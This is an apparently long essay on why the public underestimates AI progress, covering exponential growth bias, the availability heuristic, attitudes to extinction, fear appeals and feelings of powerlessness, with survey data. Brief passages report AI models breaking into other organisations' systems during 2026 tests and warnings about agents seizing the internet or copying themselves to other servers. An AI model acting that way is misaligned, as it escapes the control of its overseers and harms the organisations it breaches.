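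Some evidence also goes against Shumer's view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, people from the AI industry presumably use the strongest models far more than the economists do, yet the two groups' early forecasts were similar. Economists who follow AI closely may also have tried the best models, but if seeing them were enough to make a person expect a transformation, the industry group should have forecast more change.

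Wider use has not visibly raised the public's expectations either. ChatGPT use rose by ten percentage points between early 2025 and early 2026, while the public's average on Silver's scale rose by only 0.07 over about the same period. But this is a weak test, because even if starting to use ChatGPT had raised each new user's rating by a whole level, the average would have risen by only about 0.1.

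### Judging AI by one answer

Nobody can try AI on everything, so people have to guess from a few examples how it will do on other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected almost 19,000 such guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test problems, on subjects from moral philosophy to arithmetic.

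For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Seeing a correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not affect what they expected on arithmetic. In a statistical model fitted to the guesses, people changed their minds more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). An error on an easy question also lowered their expectations for a hard one, while a correct answer to the easy question did little to raise them.

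This could help explain why people perceive the change as small. A bookkeeper who reads that AI has solved a famous mathematics problem may not connect it with her own work, but will remember that a chatbot once got her VAT wrong. Other experiments have had similar results. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect AI to find hard what humans find hard. An AI that fails at something a child can do therefore looks hopeless, even if it can do a doctor's work. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which one system's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated systems. If that carries over to chatbots, a bad experience in 2023 could put someone off the models of 2026.

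The same habits can make people expect too much. Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched eight models' real answers. If $b$ is the expected chance of a right answer and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to foreseeing mistakes. With $\alpha = 1$, which suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, expectations fitted GPT-4 best. With $\alpha = 99$, for a user who needs to be 99% sure, they fitted GPT-4 worst, though only slightly. People had seen it do well and trusted it on questions it then got wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also reported that people expect an AI's abilities to go together, even after seeing that they don't.

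AI's abilities are very uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. So whether a person overestimates or underestimates AI may depend on which of its answers they happened to see. All the models that Vafa and colleagues tested are now obsolete, and no one in these experiments was asked what AI would be able to do in ten years.

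### Young people use it most and worry too

If using AI made people more aware of the scale of AI change, the heaviest users should expect the most change. Age seems to offer a test, because AI use differs so much between young and old. The table combines Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), from February, with the June figures in its *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026).

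| Age | Ever use chatbots | Use them daily | Expect a negative effect on society | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 48% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 38% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 35% | 59% |

Worry about AI does not rise consistently with chatbot use across age groups. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect AI to harm society. But people aged 30 to 49 are at least as likely to use chatbots daily, and 9 points fewer of them expect harm, a difference well outside the margin of error. Adults over 65 are the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, though three-quarters of them never use a chatbot. They are also the least likely to expect a negative effect, partly because 21% are unsure what the effect will be. Some of their concern may be unease about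 something unfamiliar, which differs from the concern of young adults.

Concern about jobs explains young people's worry about AI better than their use of chatbots does. Maese reported that in Gallup's 2024 survey, 78% of adults under 30 expected AI to hurt Americans' chances of getting a good job within five years, compared with 45% of people aged 65 and over. Graduates applying for jobs have more to lose than retired people, whether or not either group has used ChatGPT.

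The age figures don't clearly show that experience raises worry. They also can't show whether experience makes people expect a larger change, because none of these questions is about how large AI's effect will be.

### Why users and non-users differ

In Gallup's survey, people who said they had used AI in the past week were generally more hopeful about its effects than people who said they had not. Yet the youngest adults, who were the most likely to say they had used it, were more pessimistic than older adults. Both can be true because users and non-users also differ in many other ways, including income. In Pew Research Center's survey, 66% of people with high incomes use chatbots, compared with 41% of those with low incomes. People with high incomes are also twice as likely to expect AI to be good for them personally (34% against 17%). Their greater optimism may come from using chatbots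 or from having more money.

Causation can also run the other way. If 60% of non-users stay away mainly because they aren't interested, then users are largely people who were already interested. That interest is harder to adjust for statistically than age or income.

People also misjudge their own AI use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. Respondents to Gallup's question also have to recognise AI before they can report using it. The people it counts as users are therefore partly those who know more about AI, and any difference in their opinions could come from the knowledge, the use or both.

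An experiment could separate these. Researchers could recruit a few thousand people who use free chatbots or none, and give a random half of them the best paid model for three months, along with some difficult tasks from their own work. They would ask both groups before and after how much they expect AI to change by 2040. If Shumer is right, the group with the better model should raise its forecasts. The surveys so far give little basis for guessing whether its worry would rise, fall or stay the same.

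## Experiments on imagining fast and unfamiliar change

Someone can know exactly what AI does today and still guess badly about what it will do in five years. Most people underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage, a finding that has held up for 50 years. Many also find it hard to take an event seriously if they can't picture it, though the evidence for this is patchier. Psychologists have rarely tested either finding on AI.

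### Six doublings

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a made-up pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148. They asked what it would be after another five years. The index was nearly tripling each year, so the answer was about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

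People continued the series upwards at a steady rate, but the rate was far too low. If the index multiplied by $c$ each year, they answered as if it multiplied by about $c^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ usually below 0.2. At $\beta = 0.2$, people would expect an index that multiplies by 2.7 a year to grow by only 22% a year and reach about 400. Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) that seeing more of the series did not help.

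Economists use almost the same formula for money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, modelled a person who perceives growth at rate $r$ over $t$ periods as

$$(1+r)^{(1-\theta)t}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the bias. A person with $\theta = 0$ estimates the growth correctly, and a person with $\theta = 1$ expects none. If something doubles six times, so that $r = 1$ and $t = 6$, it grows $2^6 = 64$-fold. A person with $\theta = 0.5$ expects $2^3 = 8$-fold growth. Someone who assumes linear growth, adding the starting amount six times, expects 7-fold growth.

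At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of software tasks that AI can finish would double six times in under two years. If AI could do one-hour tasks at the start, it could do 64-hour tasks by the end, but a person with $\theta = 0.5$ would expect it to do only eight-hour tasks.

Stango and Zinman found that households with more exponential-growth bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. In *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* (2016), the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers, and about a third still ignored compounding completely. A simple graph made no difference. People also seem unaware of the bias, since participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* greatly overestimated the accuracy of their answers.

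The way growth is presented affects how well people judge it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) told some participants the growth rate and others the doubling time, and those given the doubling time showed much less bias. "Doubles every four months" is therefore a better description of AI progress than "grows by 700% a year", although they mean the same. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on charts. People extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves, especially when the points were scattered. They did better if they knew more mathematics or saw a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height.

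The public's 2037 forecast for eight-hour tasks, collected by the Forecasting Research Institute, fits this research closely. It implies a doubling every 58 months, compared with a past pace of about one every seven months. This corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.12, well within the range Wagenaar and Sagaria found. The match may be a coincidence, because some respondents may not have known the past pace.

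### What Covid taught

During the Covid pandemic, researchers could study how people perceived a real threat that was doubling every few days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average underestimated the growth by 45.7%. People who underestimate growth in this way can therefore overestimate how bad things are now while underestimating how bad they will soon be.

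In the second experiment, a random half of participants first read three sentences warning that US cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine steady growth. These participants judged the growth more accurately and supported social distancing more. But the news that cases were doubling so quickly was alarming, and could have raised support by itself.

The third experiment dealt with that problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. All participants then forecast the number 15 days ahead, but half first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. Their final forecasts were 173% higher than the other group's, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. The evidence on support is weaker, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 40 if the exercise had no effect. *Boosting the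 Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes a similar experiment with German students, in which a short lesson again reduced the bias and raised approval.

In April 2020, a forecast that repeated March's increase in US COVID-19 cases would have been more accurate than one that assumed continued doubling. The United States had about 200,000 confirmed cases at the end of March. Doubling every three days would have produced about 205 million by the end of April, or three-fifths of the population, but the actual number was a little over one million. A forecast of another 200,000 cases, as in March, would have put the total too low by a factor of less than three, while a forecast of continued doubling would have put it too high by a factor of about 200. Growth slowed partly because people stayed at home, and many did so because they understood what doubling meant.

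### Events that are hard to picture

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. If it applies to AI, people are likely to underestimate the chance of outcomes they have never seen and can't easily imagine.

An experiment from 1985 suggests that telling people to try harder to imagine unfamiliar change might backfire. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students at Arizona State University about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and low energy, and others were given strange ones, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease. Students who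 tried to imagine the strange symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read about them. An AI that takes over scientific research is probably more like the strange symptoms than the familiar ones.

Not all the research on availability has held up. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, most people wrongly thought that letters such as K appear more often at the start of English words than in third place, supposedly because words are easier to recall by their first letter. The experiment used five consonants that are all more common in third place, although most consonants are not. In 1998 Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters, in German, and found that ease of recall did not explain people's guesses.

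People also tend to expect the future to resemble the present, which disaster researchers call normalcy bias. Escaping past disasters can strengthen this bias. In experiments published in 2012, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin asked people to imagine that a hurricane was approaching their home. Those who learned that the house had come through earlier storms unharmed were less willing to take precautions, even though it had survived by luck. But when the description made clear that the earlier storms had nearly caused a disaster, people became more cautious.

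In 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Readers could see these incidents as proof that even an escaped AI does little harm, or as a disaster that almost happened. The Tinsley experiments suggest that the wording of the news report would affect which view they take.

A third idea, psychological distance, is that people think about remote events more vaguely. In 1998 Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked students to describe activities, such as reading a science fiction book, that would take place either tomorrow or next year. Students tended to describe next year's reading by its purpose, such as broadening their horizons, and tomorrow's by its details, such as turning pages. But hearing that AI is coming soon may not make people worry more about it. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that when researchers told Americans in 2024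 that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, those given the early date were not significantly more alarmed.

A vivid picture can mislead people in the other direction. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the Soviet Union. Some estimated the chance that it would break off diplomatic relations with the United States in the next year, and others the chance that it would invade Poland and then break off relations. The second outcome includes the first, so it can't be more likely, but the forecasters rated it about three times as likely. A detailed story about AI in 2027 may therefore persuade readers partly through details that should make it seem less probable.

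Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, collected many of these findings in a 2008 chapter called *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. It covered catastrophes in general, and he wrote a companion chapter on AI for the same book. One of his examples was flood insurance, which people on flood plains often refuse even at heavily subsidised prices, apparently because they can't imagine a flood worse than any they remember. He also thought that people think differently about human extinction, so that someone who would never hurt a child says that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive.

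Yudkowsky warned readers against using the list of biases to attack opponents, because anyone who knows enough biases can find one to fit any opinion they dislike. He told them to show first that an opponent has the facts wrong. His warning applies to people who say the public has "normalcy bias" about AI, since expecting a normal future is an error only if the future will be abnormal.

### How bad extinction would be

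People might also rank AI low because they don't see extinction, which some researchers fear AI could cause, as a special kind of disaster. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the gap was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

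The second gap involves far fewer deaths, but only the last outcome ends human history. People who consider the second gap greater therefore regard extinction as uniquely bad. Few participants did, unless the researchers changed the question:

| Version of the question | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
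| It makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and infertility versions suggest that people focus on the immediate deaths. More participants considered what would be lost afterwards when they felt less close to the victims or when nobody died. Participants given the reminder read that humanity could recover from an 80% loss and have a long future, but not from extinction. They could have worked this out for themselves, yet reading it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Some may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. Half of the British participants and most of the Americans still did not find extinction uniquely bad, so not all of them had simply forgotten about the future.

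Among 28 people who considered preventing such catastrophes their most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. They differ from the public in their values as well as their expectations. But the difference in values does little to explain why the public is quiet about AI, because someone who thinks the death of 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as extinction still has a strong reason to fear anything that could cause either. In the same paper's first study, 78% of Americans called extinction bad, and on average they felt strongly that humanity must prevent it.

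*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median American in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction within 100 years, and said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. When a different group ranked eight issues in 2024, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

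People were sharply split around that average. The ranks they gave extinction had a standard deviation of 2.73, whereas ranks spread evenly from first to eighth would have had one of 2.29. The larger figure means the answers clustered at the two ends, so many people must have ranked extinction at or near the top and many others at or near the bottom.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. Before asking how likely extinction would have to be, they asked half of 1,000 participants the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. The comparison made the stakes clearer, and this group's median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other participants. But when asked to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and everyday issues, the group gave no more to preventing extinction than the others did.

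In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by the size of its consequences. The training did not change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Perhaps some had earlier used a high percentage to express concern, and gave a more literal one after practising with probabilities.

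Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but differences between their control groups give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour work on extinction, the control groups averaged +0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 in March. The January group had just read about a risk that would kill everyone, which may have raised its answers. Priorities may therefore be easier to change than the results of the two interventions suggest, though perhaps not by teaching people to reason about probabilities.

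### Robots on film

Science fiction about AI gives people a picture of something they have never seen, which should make it seem more likely, but it also lets them dismiss the whole subject as fiction. Researchers have measured the first effect a little and the second hardly at all.

In a 2018 survey experiment, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening, armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The link was stronger among heavy viewers whom the researchers had reminded of such films before asking about weapons. They assigned the reminder at random, so it probably did affect answers, but people who already disliked armed robots may also have chosen different films, which could explain some of the link between viewing and opposition. By contrast, a 2016 survey of older Americans by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues found that those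 who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about real ones. The robots they remembered may have been friendly ones, such as R2-D2.

Films may also direct attention to the wrong danger. Amodei warned that software agents could seize control of the internet, but there would be little to see on screen if they did. A person who pictures metal soldiers may worry about military robots but not about a program that copies itself to another server.

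Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people treat films such as *The Terminator* as if they were evidence about real AI. The complaint applies equally to people who fear AI because of a film and people who dismiss that fear because of one. Researchers could measure this dismissal by giving everyone the same scenario from the same scientist, mentioning *The Terminator* to a random half, and asking how plausible the scenario is. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

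Fewer people now think of robots first. In a British survey that Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published in 2019, about a quarter of respondents described AI as robots. In 2026, 8% of Americans mentioned robots or science fiction to Pew. The countries and questions differ, but some people who would once have pictured robots probably now picture chatbots. That could make AI seem less absurd, but also much less dramatic.

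### From the laboratory to AI

In most experiments on exponential growth bias, participants see the numbers and then extend them badly, but most people have never seen a chart of AI progress. A plumber who expects little from AI because he has tried it twice isn't misreading an exponential curve. The bias better explains low guesses by people who follow the figures, such as economists, investors and AI researchers.

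Experts also seem to underestimate exponential growth. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with mathematical training did so. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) found serious flaws in one of the field's classic studies, and used it to show how easily experienced researchers make the same mistake. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. A bias equally strong in everyone can't explain why the public expects less change than experts do, but the bias could explain part of the gap if it is weaker among people who know more mathematics.

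It is also unclear what is growing exponentially. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the research directly, describing AI as perhaps "another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function". It extrapolates a doubling every seven months and concludes that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, though it adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, according to Fithian, and 5,000 times that is 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. An AI that could do two months' work alone would be extraordinary, but "5,000 times more capable" is an odd description of it, because nobody would say that about an employee trusted with a two-month project instead of a four-minute task.

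If each doubling of task length makes AI more useful by about the same amount, someone who expects steady progress over six doublings is right about how useful AI will become. But if most of the value lies in long tasks, because a company can hand over a whole project instead of a fragment of one, that person will badly underestimate the change. Whether linear thinking is a mistake therefore depends on the unit used to measure progress, and psychology experiments can't settle which unit is right.

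A bias towards the familiar is often correct. Schonger and Sele note that growth in the real world usually runs into a limit, so an S-shaped curve may fit better in the long run than an exponential one. Airliners became much faster between the 1930s and the late 1950s, and extending that trend would have predicted routine supersonic travel by now, but today's airliners fly no faster than the first big jets. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI work at Microsoft, for writing as if exponential progress were certain to continue. By contrast, *empiricists vs extrapolators*, an essay from the American think tank FAI, calls the repeated underestimation of AI "exponential blindness" and compares the public to people who stay on the beach after the sea has pulled back.

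So far, people who extended the trend in AI have predicted its progress more accurately than those who expected it to flatten, at least on tests of what AI can do. That record is a much stronger reason to think the public expects too little than any experiment with a pollution index. It doesn't guarantee that the next six doublings will happen, since they will need more chips, electricity and money than the last six.

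The missing experiment would show people real charts or scenarios of AI progress and measure whether they then expect more change. Two recent trials come close. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* randomly assigned people to one of three videos in June 2026, then measured their expectations for jobs and incomes, their views on regulation and whether they signed up to learn new skills. Fossett (2026) registered the other trial, *Anticipating AI*, to test whether beliefs about technological progress affect what people decide to learn, but withheld the summary so that participants would not find out what it was testing. Neither registration includes results. Sign-ups are an especially useful measure because they show what people do, while the Covid and extinction experiments measured only what people said they supported.

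## Evidence on the feeling that nothing can be done

Most Americans feel they have little control over AI, and most don't trust the companies that build it or the government to regulate it. These feelings could explain why many people worry but few act, though researchers have hardly tested this explanation for AI. In experiments, mostly on health, people respond more to a frightening message when it tells them what to do, although a message without that advice rarely makes matters worse. The feeling of powerlessness is also partly realistic, since one citizen has very little influence over what AI companies build.

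### One warning with two endings

The best-known theory of how people react to frightening messages is the extended parallel process model, which the American communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). In this model, a person first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop there. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

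Suppose a pharmacist in Tulsa reads Dario Amodei's September warning about AI agents taking over the internet. Her pharmacy orders all its medicines online, so the threat seems serious and close. The article doesn't suggest anything she can do, and she can't think of anything herself. According to Witte, she will try to control her fear instead of the danger. She may stop thinking about the subject, decide that Amodei is exaggerating, or resent the article as an attempt to manipulate her.

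Suppose the article also says that her state senate will vote next Tuesday on a bill requiring safety tests for AI, that a similar bill failed by two votes last year, and that her senator's office answers the phone until five. The threat is the same, but she knows how to make a phone call and has some reason to think it might help. Witte's model predicts that this makes her more likely to deal with the danger by calling.

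If the pharmacist only half believes that a phone call would help, the size of the threat matters too. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes a "critical point" at which the threat begins to outweigh a person's confidence in the remedy. She might still call her state senator after a moderate warning, but the call might seem absurd after a warning of human extinction. On this theory, people who describe a very large change need to offer a remedy that seems large enough to match it.

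Witte also cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident, when European governments were trying to reassure people. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened.

It is often hard to tell which process is at work. Witte counts angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, but the protesters could reasonably answer that they are trying to get rid of the reactor. A reader who dismisses an AI warning as marketing may be calming themselves, or may simply doubt the source. Witte's standard examples, such as sunscreen and condoms, also protect the person who uses them, whereas the pharmacist's call protects her only if many other people call too.

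### What frightening messages do

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest review of the experiments. It combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, and compared those who received a more frightening message with those who received a milder one or none. The effects below are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.29 means the average person who got the more frightening message ended up more in line with its advice than about 61% of the comparison group.

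| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Advice to do something once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Advice to do something repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

Messages with efficacy statements had effects about twice as large as messages without them, as Witte's model predicts. But messages without them still worked on average, which is evidence against the stronger claim that such messages backfire. Advice for professionals often repeats that claim. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, for example, warns that health messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce a risk.

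Some experiments did find that frightening messages backfired. In one from 1990, the effect of such a message was −0.55 when efficacy was low and 0.64 when it was high, but each figure came from only 42 people. A 2009 experiment on smoking, with nearly 280 people behind each figure, found −0.01 and 0.81, so the message had almost no effect when efficacy was low. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues analysed the few experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did, and similarly found that more threat helped only when efficacy was high.

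All of this is indirect evidence about AI. Only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society. The efficacy figures also come from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

Telling people that an action will work doesn't necessarily convince them. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* describes an experiment with about 370 people in which one article was meant to persuade readers that they could follow the measures and that the measures worked. Readers became slightly more confident that they could follow the measures, but no more convinced that the measures worked. A more threatening article didn't strengthen readers' intentions to follow the measures, but it also barely made them feel more threatened. Persuading people that a step would work is probably harder with AI, because experts disagree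 about which steps would work.

Avoidance fits the AI polls better than denial does. Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned, even about human survival, whereas a person in denial would say there is nothing to worry about. Someone who avoids the subject can answer a pollster honestly and then not think about AI for a month.

### Little control and little trust

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports that in June 2025, 57% of adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Another 30% felt they had some, and 13% a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control rose six points in a year, to 61%.

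The question was about AI in people's own lives, so a person who can't switch off the AI summaries in a search engine might say "no control" and still believe that Congress could stop anyone building advanced AI. Others may be thinking of their jobs. Young people in focus groups told the pollster for the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) that AI was shifting power towards employers.

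Most Americans have little trust in those who do have control. In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% answered "not so much". Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

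Part of the distrust in government depends on who is president. Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in regulation rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. But many people don't expect the other party to do better. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapprove of how President Trump has handled AI, and that few Americans think either party has an advantage on the issue.

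People know roughly what they want done. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But many of them don't seem to believe that anyone will do it, which Witte would call low response efficacy.

Distrust alone doesn't explain why people stay quiet, because it can also make them angry enough to act. The sociologist William Gamson argued in 1968 that people are most likely to mobilise when they distrust the authorities but believe they can influence them. If he is right, Americans already have the distrust needed for a large movement on AI but lack the belief that they can influence the authorities.

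### Leaving it to the government

Some people may avoid a frightening subject because they trust the authorities to deal with it. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, proposed that people who feel an issue is beyond them feel helpless, so they depend on the government. In their account, because depending on someone unreliable is unpleasant, these people come to trust the government more, and then avoid news that might weaken that trust.

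In the spring of 2010, after a recession, researchers gave 58 Canadians a description of the economy to read. Half read a simple description and half a complicated one. Those who read the complicated one ticked fewer things they could do to get through the recession (5.1 out of 18, compared with 7.2). They also felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more and were keener to avoid hearing about the economy.

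In another of the five studies, 163 Americans read that the country had either 240 or only 40 years of oil left. People who found energy policy complicated were more inclined to "turn a blind eye" than people who found it simple, but the difference was clear only among those who read the 40-year figure. If people respond to AI in the same way, describing it as both very complicated and very urgent could drive away those who feel least able to follow it.

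These studies were small, and several results were barely statistically significant. A related paper, *God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008), found that people who felt less in control became more supportive of outside powers, including a God who controls events. A later replication with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States found no such effect on belief in God, but it did not test trust in government.

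Low trust in 2026 makes the last part of the chain less plausible for AI. Two-thirds of Americans have little or no faith in government regulation, so they have little trust to protect by avoiding the news. Shepherd and Kay's process doesn't need much trust, though. The Canadians who read the complicated description rated their trust in the government at only 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. The chain also starts with feeling ignorant, but in August 2026, 59% of Americans told Rutgers University researchers that they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Many of them were overconfident, but the chain depends on how much people think they know.

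The first link could still matter without any trust. People who find AI bewildering may overlook things they could do about it, as the Canadians ticked fewer ways to save money.

### Preferring not to know

Psychologists and economists use the term information avoidance for choosing not to learn something that is free and relevant. This differs from being too busy to read about a subject. The Hastings Center's *Motivated Ignorance* describes the difference as one between avoiding the pain of being informed and avoiding the effort of becoming informed.

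Some people will pay to avoid information. When Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff offered students a free herpes test, about 5% gave up $10 to avoid testing for the milder type, and about 16% did so for the type that usually causes genital herpes. Emily Oster and colleagues studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness. Few took the genetic test, and those who didn't planned their work and retirement much as if they were not at risk. People who half expect AI to take their job but go on planning as before may be doing something similar.

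People avoid information more when they can't use it. In a 2012 experiment by Darya Melnyk and James Shepperd, women who read about controllable causes of breast cancer were less likely to turn down information about their own risk than women who read about uncontrollable causes. This is the best support for the idea that powerlessness keeps people from learning about AI, though powerlessness probably explains only part of the avoidance. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey across 48 countries, about a fifth of people who avoided the news said they did so because there was nothing they could do with the information, and about twice as many said they did so because the news put them in a bad mood.

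People may also deny that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in 2014. In one of their experiments, 55% of Republicans accepted a forecast of global warming when the proposed remedy was free-market innovation, but only 22% did when it was government regulation. Democrats' answers hardly differed between the two remedies.

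The public has less reason for solution aversion with AI, because strict regulation is popular in both parties. Rutgers University found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want it. Solution aversion seems more likely among people who would lose something from a slowdown, such as investors, engineers at AI companies, or students who rely on chatbots to pass their classes.

### The unstoppable race

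Some critics think the industry teaches people to feel powerless. If its leaders keep saying that nobody can stop AI, or that China will build it if America doesn't, people may conclude that there is no point in objecting. The argument fits Witte's theory, because talk of a race makes the threat seem bigger and every national law seem useless, a combination that should lead people to control their fear instead of the danger.

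No published experiment seems to test this on AI, and pollsters usually ask what people want rather than whether they think advanced AI can be stopped. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), only 5% supported the current path of fast, unregulated development, but someone could oppose that path and still think it inevitable.

The closest experiment may be one on speed limits, published by Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons in 2012. Participants read that lower limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the government would definitely introduce them, and others read that it probably would. Those who read "definitely" liked the idea more than people who had read neither, and those who read "probably" liked it less. So people seem to accept something certain but resist something that is only likely.

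The share of Americans who are mainly concerned about AI has stayed at about half for three years. If they thought AI was inevitable, one might expect them to have warmed to it. Perhaps most people don't regard the outcome as settled, or perhaps they find it easier to accept a speed limit than a machine that might take their job.

Talk of a race doesn't always lead to resignation. Americans had heard for decades that the Soviet Union would build any weapon they gave up, yet in the early 1980s the campaign for a nuclear freeze became one of the largest protest movements in the country's history. It made one simple demand, that both sides stop building more nuclear weapons.

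### Resigned about privacy

Researchers have studied this kind of resignation most closely in online privacy. In 2015 Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper reported a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. Most (84%) agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% agreed that they had come to accept that they had little control. The researchers classed the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned. The true figure may be lower if some of them agreed automatically.

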